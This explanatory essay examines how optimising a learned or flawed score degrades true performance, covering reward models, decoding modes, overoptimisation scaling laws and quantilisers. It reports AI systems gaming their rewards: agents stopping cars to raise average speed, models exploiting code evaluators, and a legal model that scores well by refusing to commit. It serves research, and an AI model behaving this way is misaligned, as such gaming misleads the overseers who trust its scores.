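A reward model fitted to people's overall judgements can go badly wrong even if its designers leave nothing out on purpose, because those judgements cover very few of the options. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. People have judged almost none of these, so nearly all the scores are the model's extrapolations.

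This matters more when options have many features. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 1,000 features, but the options that people compared differ in only 100 of them. The comparisons give no information about the other 900 weights, so training leaves them at their initial values, say 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Held-out comparisons from the same pool won't reveal the problem, because those 900 features don't vary there either.

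If each of the 900 features shifts by one unit in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 3 (0.1 × √900). If a search instead chooses each direction to match the sign of the feature's weight, the effects add up and the score rises by 90. A random shift has a 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰ chance of matching all of those choices. With nine unchecked features instead of 900, the search would raise the score by 0.9 and a random shift would typically change it by 0.3, so the search's advantage grows with the number of unchecked features.

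The example overstates the problem for a linear score, because designers often penalise large weights during training, which would shrink the 900 useless ones towards zero and largely fix the score. A neural network has no such easy remedy, because the same weights handle both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

This also explains *adversarial inputs*, which someone builds to make a model's output badly wrong, often by working out which small changes would push the output in the desired direction and making all of them at once. Random changes of the same size usually do little, as in the linear example. A system that maximises a learned score also selects changes that push a model's output in one direction, so it can produce adversarial inputs even though nobody intends an attack.

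According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR AI, how likely a main system is to exploit a learned helper, such as a reward model, depends on how the two are connected. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper if it is trained on the helper's output. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal has little to do with that output, as when the helper is a tool that inspects the main system's internals. The risk also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computation it can spend on finding an exploit.

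Learned opponents in games have the same weakness. Researchers often train game-playing agents, such as simulated sumo wrestlers, to be good at the game in general. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI researcher Adam Gleave described training agents only to beat one particular opponent. This was often easy, and the winning agent could exploit a flaw in its opponent by behaving in a way that looked silly. Robot planners exploit learned scores in a similar way.

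The search by Kwa and colleagues for high-scoring text, described earlier, ended at a text that an ordinary chat model would practically never produce, yet the score rose only modestly. So a search can reach very abnormal options without finding an enormous error.

This mechanism requires that some directions are unchecked, that the search can move along them, and that the options there are worse than their scores imply. A search that only picks the best of a few ordinary samples can hardly move along those directions.

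### The most probable text is not a typical one

Language models have a built-in score, the probability that they assign to a text. The most probable item in a distribution, called the mode, can be quite unlike a typical sample, so choosing a model's most probable text may not give good output.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but there are about 17 trillion sequences with exactly ten tails, and together they have a probability of 13%. All heads comes up about once in 38,000 tries. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar coin to explain why a random draw from a language model almost never produces the mode, which is the most probable output. Draws come from the "typical set", where the probability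 per token is close to the distribution's average.

The mode, or most probable output, can be rare without being bad. Machine translation researchers were among the first to find out how bad it can be. Translation programs of the 2010s looked for the most probable translation with beam search, which builds translations one token at a time and keeps only a fixed number of partial translations (often ten) at each step. It can therefore discard the beginning of the most probable translation and never find it.

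Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so the search could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was the empty string.

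As a result, exact search scored only 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search that kept ten partial translations at each step scored 30.3. Beam search did well partly because it failed to find the model's most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", and found this dependence on errors highly unsatisfactory.

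The problem was worst for long sentences. For nearly all sentences above 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty, because each added token lowers a translation's probability. If a model gives each token of a good 40-token translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 5,000 would score higher, even though sampling from the model would rarely produce it. At the same 0.8 per token, a good 20-token translation has a probability of about 1 in 87, well above that of the empty output.

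Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty outputs by requiring each translation to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, but many were still far too short. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search did slightly better than beam search on the sentences they could test (37.9 against 37.0). So most of the error was in how the model's probabilities compared translations of different lengths.

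In open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable, repetition was the more common failure. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, then a leading language model, continue a story about unicorns in the Andes. With a beam width of 32, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With a width of 64 or more, it stopped immediately. The model assigned much lower probability to text written by people than to the output of beam search, and the probability of the human text varied more from word to word.

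Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase occurs, the model becomes more likely to repeat it, and this held for the vast majority of phrases they tested. A search for probable text therefore tends to enter a loop and stay there. Unrestricted sampling also gave poor results, because there are so many improbable words that some get chosen, and the text soon loses coherence. They instead sampled each word from the smallest set of likely words whose total probability passes a threshold.

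These results could be due to bad models. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) identifies one cause, a training technique called label smoothing, which deliberately takes about five percentage points of probability away from the correct token. Over a long sentence, these losses accumulate until the empty translation outscores the correct one.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) argues that even a perfect model's most probable output could be bad. Its example has 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely good abstracts for a scientific paper, and ten bad outputs that occasionally contaminate the training data. Each good abstract has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, so a bad output will be the most probable unless the contamination rate is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a model that has learned the data perfectly must rank a bad output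 first, though it will produce one only once in a trillion draws. For a sentence with just 20 good translations and the same number of bad outputs as before, the contamination rate would have to exceed one in three for a bad output to rank first.

Other kinds of error make the mode better than a typical draw. Yoshida and colleagues also describe 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A typical story has about ten mistakes, but the most probable stories have none. They give the chance of drawing a story without mistakes as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, as with the coin. The mode is degenerate when good outputs vary widely but some bad output is always the same.

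### What newer models do

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts. They tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and two versions of it trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Some of the other most probable responses repeated the prompt. When the original model's most probable response was not empty, it was mostly answering a factual question with a single correct answer, which fits the explanation that the problem arises when a prompt has many good answers.

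Exact search on much larger models would take a lot of computation, so the more recent evidence concerns greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, because a likely first token can lead to an unlikely sentence, but it is the usual approximation and still causes problems.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, on competition mathematics. A response counted as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model produced some looping responses when randomness was set low, including 76% of responses from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% from a related one with 32 billion. Several models trained only to follow instructions looped little.

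In the same experiments, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, against 4% for the larger model whose output it had learned to imitate. If it had learned perfectly, the rates would have matched, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. They demonstrate one mechanism with an artificial puzzle. At a fork with five branches, the training examples take the correct branch 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot tell which branch is correct splits the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable single move, so greedy decoding chooses it every time, even though the model gives moving forward a total probability of 70%.

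More randomness reduces looping but doesn't remove its cause. At high randomness settings, the small models stopped looping but still gave longer answers than the larger model. Qwen tells users not to use greedy decoding when its Qwen3 models are set to reason before answering, because it can lead to "endless repetitions".

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits. Open models looped on 15% to 62% of them. Models available only through a company's interface looped less, on about 5% to 23%, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the low end. Most of those models never looped on an ordinary mathematics competition. The researchers used each company's default settings, so these figures do not show how often the models would loop if they always chose the most probable output.

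Greedy decoding is still reasonable and popular for short factual answers. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists repetitive and predictable text as a common fault of deterministic methods and notes that Google's Gemini report uses greedy decoding. The empty translations of 2019 came from an older generation of models. The problem is milder in everyday use with newer models, but the published exact searches are too small in scale to show what the modes of the largest current models look like.

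### Why errors should hurt rather than help

An abnormal option could, in principle, be abnormally good, as Armstrong argues in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. Suppose maximising a score U first raises true value V and then lowers it, and define another goal, V′ = 2U − V. V′ equals U wherever V does, so the score has an equally good record for both goals. But when V falls below U, V′ exceeds U by the same amount. For someone whose goal is V′, hard optimisation of the score therefore works better than expected.

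In the budget example, V′ = ln x − ln y. Someone with this goal wants as much x and as little y as possible, so they would be very happy with (9.999, 0.001). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such goals by assuming that true value rises with every attribute. So for omitted features, the asymmetry arises because people mostly want the neglected things, and those things compete with the measured ones for resources.

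Armstrong also gives a more natural example of a reverse Goodhart problem. The true goal is the average welfare of a population, and the score is the welfare of its worst-off member. Everyone else is at least as well off as that person, so if the score is very high, the average must be at least as high. A commenter objected that giving the worst-off all of the weight instead of 90% of it would probably lower average welfare. That may be true, but the loss would be limited, unlike in the budget example.

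Unchecked regions of a learned score require a different explanation, because the asymmetry there is that good outcomes are rare among the options a search can reach. A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that a powerful search for a high score will by default go far outside the range of familiar cases, and that agreement between score and value within that range is not a good reason to expect agreement outside it. Without another reason, the options found there should be about as valuable as unfamiliar options normally are. This would hardly matter if half of all unfamiliar options were excellent, but it matters a great deal for text, because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish.

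Sometimes there is another reason to trust a stand-in measure at extreme values. The commenter's example is an object's mass as a stand-in for the number of protons and neutrons in it. The laws of physics tie the two together well beyond the range people have measured, so a search for the heaviest object would stay accurate until it produced a black hole. A designer with a comparable reason can answer this part of the argument.

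A distribution's mode can be degenerate even when good outcomes are common. In the example of the scientific abstracts, good outputs vastly outnumber bad ones and almost every draw is good. The most probable single output is still a bad one, because the probability of drawing a good output is divided among so many that each is very unlikely.

### Agents that do not search against their own values

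Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people apply this argument too widely. In a comment exchange on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he compares two systems built to make diamonds, one that maximises a grader's rating of its plans and one that values diamonds. He argues that the first design requires a grader that is robust against adversarial inputs, which he considers a ridiculously hard problem. The second system has no use for a plan that only looks as if it would produce diamonds, so it has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it.

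Turner cites himself as evidence. He cares about his brother, presumably in some imperfect way, and he doesn't expect that becoming much more intelligent would make him ruin his brother's life. He would not rate an enormous number of plans and carry out the top one, because he knows that its high rating would probably be a mistake.

The budget example partly supports his point. An agent that cares about y half as much as it should, and so maximises ln x + 0.5 ln y, chooses about (6.7, 3.3), where true value is 3.10, higher than at the start. If it cares a tenth as much as it should, it chooses about (9.1, 0.9), where true value is 2.11. That loss is far smaller than the collapse that occurs when the agent ignores y entirely. Imperfect values can lead to tolerable results even under full optimisation, if they include everything that matters and the agent judges its options accurately.

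An agent's tendency to avoid plans it would regard as errors offers less protection when its values leave something out. An agent that values only x makes no mistake about x when it takes everything from y, but its designers may also value y. Turner's objection therefore applies mainly to errors in evaluating plans and does not affect the theorem about omitted features.

The objection also does not cover systems that explicitly search against a scorer, which do exactly what Turner warns against. Best-of-n with a reward model ranks options by a fixed score and keeps the winner. Beam search does this with probabilities, and a planner does it when it picks the action sequence that a learned model rates highest. None of them can detect when a high score is a mistake. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is also this kind of search, but it happens during training. Training had already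 pushed Stiennon and colleagues' summariser towards whatever the reward model overrated, so the finished system wrote about gymnastics without comparing thousands of drafts first.

Turner's point fits people, and it might fit future AI systems whose training gives them goals of their own instead of a score to maximise. It is disputed whether such systems could do without an internal evaluation that their own planning then exploits. A critic in the same exchange argued that builders will still have to learn how to get the benefits of planning without its dangers. Turner replied that he objects only to designs in which the planner works to maximise a grader's output, not to planning in general.

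## What happens to true performance as optimisation gets stronger

Omitted features and unchecked directions explain why true value can fall, but only experiments can show when it starts to fall. These experiments must measure true value separately from the score. Stiennon and colleagues paid people to judge the summaries, which is expensive when comparing many levels of optimisation. Most later experiments replace people with a cheaper measure that the optimiser has no access to.

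### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the standard of true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels, optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. All the language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the measurements are dated, but later researchers still use the method and the curves.

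Gao and colleagues varied optimisation strength in two ways. For best-of-n they raised n as far as 60,000, and for reinforcement learning they trained for longer. They measured the distance from the starting model by *KL divergence*, which is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the log(p/p₀) in Stiennon and colleagues' penalty. For best-of-n this equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

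- best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

V is the gain over the starting model. The constant α sets how quickly true value rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. (This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the summarisation work.) The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimisation.

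The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2 (about 150 samples) and returns to zero at d = 4 (about 24 million samples). Halving β would double the peak's height and move it to d = 4. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true value peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even the larger reward models were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantial improvement, while training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. The system that wrote the answers was tested at only two sizes, 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The peak lay in nearly the same place for both, and the score overstated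 true value by nearly the same amount. The larger system gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Training can change a model's wording in ways that affect neither score but still increase the divergence, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the strength of different methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted true value against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true value.

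Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty like the one Stiennon and colleagues used. It made training settle closer to the starting model, but true value at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it was like stopping training early. The penalty also raised the small model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between score and true value. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and they ran their other experiments without a penalty.

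The fall in true value rules out the simplest explanation, independent normal errors, under which true value would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers drift away from those on which the small model learned. They did not test this separately. If it is right, fresh comparisons along the way should help. Splitting a distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, changes the predicted gain to

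k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so the extra gain is βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that distances add up, and it can't hold for very large k.

The main weakness of the method is that its curves measure departure from the scores of one model, the gold model, which are only a rough guide to what people want. One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The system's best of ten answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

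### Later versions of the experiment

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its proxy for true performance was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the fall in win rates and may have made it worse. The rise and fall in performance therefore doesn't depend on an explicit reward model to exploit.

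Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the original design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the smaller reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true value reached at each. This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M). The pattern held for all three sizes of reward model, with noisy labels, and under both best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

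√(log M) grows slowly, rising only from about 2.5 to 3.6 over a 500-fold increase in data. The exact formula is less certain, since plain log M fitted almost as well in several of the settings.

Aouad and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for this growth. Suppose true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the value of any others. The best anyone can do is pick the best of those 2pM, so for a KL divergence of K the gain is at most

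σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K is well past log(pM), there is no information left for further optimisation to use. The good fit is somewhat surprising, because real reward models generalise to responses outside their data and the gold scores that Aouad and colleagues examined were skewed rather than normal. The bound implies that the gain has a ceiling, but it does not imply that the gain falls.

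### Sudden falls as agents grow more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote both the true reward and the flawed one by hand. They trained agents on the flawed reward in four simulated environments and increased optimisation strength mainly by making the agents' neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

| Environment | Flaw in the score | True reward in larger networks |
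|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID policy | Penalises health costs too little | No fall |
| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
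| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces the patient's costs | Gradual fall |

In the third case, a self-driving car on a slip road has to merge onto a motorway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. With 20 cars on the motorway, merging might bring every car down to a speed of 9, while stopping leaves 20 cars at 10 and one at 0, an average of about 9.5. Stopping therefore scores higher, even though the passenger in the stopped car never reaches their destination.

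Someone who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning. All of those agents merge, so a curve fitted to their results can only predict how well larger networks would merge. Stopping is a different strategy, and its low true reward doesn't appear in any measurement until a network is capable of finding it. The score then rises quickly, which looks like progress.

Gao and colleagues could extrapolate successfully, probably because they averaged over many questions. Gold scores jumped around on the riddle above, but such jumps occur at different points for different questions, so the average is smooth. An agent with a single task doesn't benefit from this averaging. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a comparable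 threshold in language models. In one coding environment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited the evaluator only 8% of the time, and only larger models did so frequently.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between score and true reward early in training and at the highest score. In most cases it was strongly positive even where true reward fell, so a good correlation gave little protection against that fall. They also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their behaviour with that of a trusted smaller agent. Each detector they reported did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

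Whether true reward falls can depend on how one varies optimisation strength. With the first Riverraid score, larger networks did not lower true reward, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that score for longer, true reward rose and then fell. In the traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely lowered true reward while the score stayed about the same.

Some of these falls also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage from acting before the danger is visible. The traffic example is more convincing, because leaving a car on the slip road indefinitely is clearly a bad outcome.

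### How often a random flawed reward causes a fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) randomly generated small environments, including grids, trees and cliffs. In each one they drew a true reward and a second reward, then blended the two to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They gradually increased optimisation strength from random behaviour to the best possible behaviour under the proxy. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That percentage depends on the mix of proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that optimising a flawed reward often does not cause this decline.

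One explanation is geometric. An agent's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The achievable sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction within it. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then moves along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. True reward can start to fall when the optimiser changes direction.

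In a two-dimensional version, an agent divides up to ten hours between tasks x and y, starting with two hours on each. True value is 2x + y and the score is x + 2y. The fastest way to raise the score is to add two hours of y for each hour of x, until time runs out at (4, 6). By then, true value has risen from 6 to 14. The agent can still raise the score by moving hours from x to y, so it ends at (0, 10), where true value has fallen to 10.

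If the score were 3x + 2y, the agent would run out of time at (5.6, 4.4) and then move hours the other way, ending at (10, 0), where true value is 20, the highest possible. Both scores have the wrong weights, but only the original one makes the agent move hours in the wrong direction once time runs out.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the score's direction and the true reward's. The agent stops as soon as

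(score gained) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · (length of the score's weight vector)

When a step satisfies this inequality, it would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle θ. In the first example the angle is about 37°, so the threshold is 0.6 × √5, or 1.34. The agent gains 2.24 per unit of distance at first but would gain only 0.71 along the boundary, so it stops at (4, 6), which is the peak.

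The rule can stop the agent too early when the designer is unsure about the angle. The angle for 3x + 2y is about 7°, which gives a threshold of 0.45 and lets the agent continue to (10, 0). A designer who knew only that the angle was at most 37° would have to use a threshold of 2.16. The agent would then stop at (5.6, 4.4) and give up 22% of the achievable true value, even though continuing would have been safe.

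In the random environments, the rule prevented every fall, but it reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Overestimating θ only makes the agent stop too soon, but underestimating it can remove the protection altogether. For a language model, the designer would also have to estimate the frequencies of an enormous number of actions, so the rule is more useful as an explanation than as a practical tool.

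### Exploitation in recent language models

*Better Call Reward* (2026) measures the early part of a training run on legal reasoning, using accuracy on 84 held-out questions to represent true performance. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the training score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. The model had learned to score well by refusing to commit to an answer, and performance fell on all 16 legal tasks. If there was a peak, it came within the first 3% of training. With only 84 questions and three checkpoints, the speed of the decline is uncertain.

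The starting point mattered more than the amount of training in *Countdown-Code* (2026), a coding test in which the experimenters could compute the true reward but withheld it from training. Only two of eight models learned to exploit the flawed reward. The experimenters then took models that had not learned to exploit it and fine-tuned them on examples that included some exploits. These models began reinforcement learning with an exploitation rate near zero but learned to exploit the reward within 100 steps. In two of them, the rate peaked at 80–90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

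The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. If an exploit turns up once in a million attempts, there is about a 10% chance that it will appear at all in a run of 100,000 attempts. If it turns up once in 1,000, it will appear about 100 times in the same run and be rewarded each time. Two starting exploitation rates can therefore both be near zero and carry very different risks.

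Repeated sampling has a related problem when an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) used human experts to recheck accepted answers to mathematics problems, and the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed. If a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong when half of all attempts are correct, but about 91% are wrong when one attempt in 1,000 is correct. More attempts on the same problem don't change that percentage. But problems that need many attempts tend to be those where correct answers are rare, so more sampling adds mostly unreliable successes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on imperfect code tests in which the best number of attempts was often small.

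### Where more optimisation kept helping

True value does not always rise to a peak and then fall as optimisation gets stronger. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), reinforcement learning against models that score each step of an argument produced near-perfect scores while accuracy stagnated. The review *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true value can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

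One of the flawed rewards used in the game Riverraid remained useful. It rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised shooting, whereas the true reward was the game's own points. Larger networks shot less but steered better, so they survived longer and earned more points by passing more checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which kept them alive without any skill.

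*SpecBench* (2026) found that more capable coding agents were less prone to inflated results. This need not contradict Pan and colleagues, who trained every agent against the flawed reward, whereas SpecBench compares existing models of different ability. A better programmer can more often pass the tests by writing a program that works. Results were more inflated on longer tasks. The largest gap attributed to reward hacking was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those over 25,000.

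In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents chose training data for small language models over several rounds, and gains on the benchmarks the agents could see carried over to hidden ones. In 24 of 45 settings, the final model did worse on the hidden benchmarks than the model from the round with the best visible gain. The visible gain had also fallen by the final round in those settings, so the drop isn't evidence of overoptimisation.

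Changing what the score covers can also prevent a fall in true performance. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training an agent to order onions for a simulated business. When the reward was calculated separately for each morning's order, it rose while the value of the business over 90 days declined. The reward did not account for the delivery trucks, minimum orders and working capital that onions shared with other products, or for unsold stock carried over to later days. Rewarding profit over the full 90 days removed the discrepancy by construction, because that profit was what the experimenters cared about.

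## Sampling from the top fraction instead of taking the maximum

When designers don't know the right thing to reward, or can't measure it, they can keep the flawed score and change the rule that uses it to choose. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed such a rule in 2015, which she called a quantiliser, and published a paper on it in 2016. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the quantiliser as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The score steers the choice towards good results, and a reference distribution keeps it close to things people might do.

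### How a quantiliser chooses

The designer picks a reference distribution γ and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantiliser then does three things.

1. It ranks the options by score.
2. It goes down the ranking from the top until the options it has passed have a total probability of q under γ.
3. It draws one of those options at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

Suppose a hospital wants a shorter waiting list, and the score is the percentage by which the list shrinks. The reference distribution is how often hospital managers choose each option when given this task. The table shows how often each rule would choose each option.

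| Option | Score | Reference (q = 1) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike patients off the list untreated | 20 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Open clinics at weekends | 8 | 9% | 18% | 90% | 0% |
| Send patients to other hospitals | 5 | 30% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Remind patients of appointments | 3 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Change nothing | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | | 3.6 | 5.4 | 9.2 | 20 |

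At q = 0.5, the quantiliser samples from the top half of the probability under γ. The top three options make up 40%, so only 10 of the reminders' 40 percentage points are included. The quantiliser therefore sends reminders 20% of the time and doubles the probability of each of the top three options.

When q is 1, the rule imitates the managers. As q shrinks, it concentrates on the highest-scoring options. In this example it already matches argmax at q = 0.01, because the top option alone has a probability of 1%. When the probability is spread finely over many options, the rule matches argmax only as q approaches zero. Even then, the maximum is only over options that γ can produce, because a quantiliser never picks an option with zero probability under γ, however high its score.

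The fraction q is measured by probability, not by the number of options. A million minor variations on a strange plan take up no more of the top 1% than their combined probability under γ, so listing the same plan many times does not make the system more likely to choose it.

The designer has to supply γ. It can come from human demonstrations of the task, as in Carey's (2019) *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, or from a model trained to imitate people, like the starting model for the summariser.

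### What it costs to sample

Nobody can rank every possible text, so in practice a system would draw N options from γ, score them, keep the qN with the highest scores and pick one of those at random. With q = 0.01 and N = 10,000, it picks one of the 100 top-scoring options.

Drawing N options from γ and picking one at random from the top fraction q of them never makes an option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, even when N is small. Option a appears Nγ(a) times on average among the draws, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being the final pick. The probability of choosing a is therefore at most Nγ(a)/(qN) = γ(a)/q. A small sample lowers the score somewhat, because the best draws won't always match the true top fraction.

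More computation makes a quantiliser more accurate without making it optimise harder, whereas every extra draw in best-of-n strengthens the selection.

The method needs at least 1/q draws, because the top fraction q of a smaller sample would be less than one option. It therefore needs at least 100 draws for q = 0.01 and a billion for q = 10⁻⁹. At one second per draw, a billion draws would take a single machine 32 years.

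There is probably no general shortcut. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) is about algorithms that turn samples from one distribution into approximate samples from another. It shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no general algorithm of this kind can run in time polynomial in the logarithm of the largest density ratio. For a quantiliser, that logarithm is log(1/q).

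A quantiliser's running time probably can't grow only modestly with log(1/q), because it could then quickly solve any puzzle whose answers are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Suppose γ produces random 100-bit strings, and a string scores 1 if it solves the puzzle and 0 otherwise. A quantiliser with q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ must return a solution if one exists, yet log₂(1/q) is only 100.

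So a very small q requires directed search. One suggestion is to train the system to find high-scoring options while a second model looks for patterns of hidden cost that the system incurs much more often than γ does. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, could train both at once. But this would protect only against patterns the second model can learn, a weaker guarantee than the one below.

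### Why hidden costs grow by at most 1/q

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser chooses option a. If a lies entirely within the top fraction, Q(a) = γ(a)/q. If it lies on the boundary, Q(a) is smaller, and if it lies below, Q(a) is zero. So for every option

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the option's hidden cost, which is zero or positive. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality. Adding up over all options gives

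EQ[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a) · c(a) / q = Eγ[c] / q

where EQ is the average over the quantiliser's choices and Eγ is the average over the reference distribution. If the hidden cost averages k under the reference, then, since V = U − c,

EQ[V] ≥ EQ[U] − k/q

The proof doesn't depend on what c is, so the designer doesn't need to know which options are flawed, how bad they are, or whether their flaws are related to their scores.

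Suppose that striking patients off untreated causes a hidden harm of 50 and the other options cause none. The managers do this 1% of the time, so their average hidden harm is 0.5. The average rises to 1 at q = 0.5, to 5 at q = 0.1 and to 50 under argmax. Subtracting these harms from the average scores gives true values of 3.1 for the managers, 4.4 at q = 0.5, 4.2 at q = 0.1 and −30 for argmax.

The same bound applies to the probability of an accident if we set c to 1 for options that cause one and 0 for the rest. If people's choices cause a serious accident one time in a million, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will do so at most one time in 10,000. The bound covers a single decision and weakens over repeated decisions.

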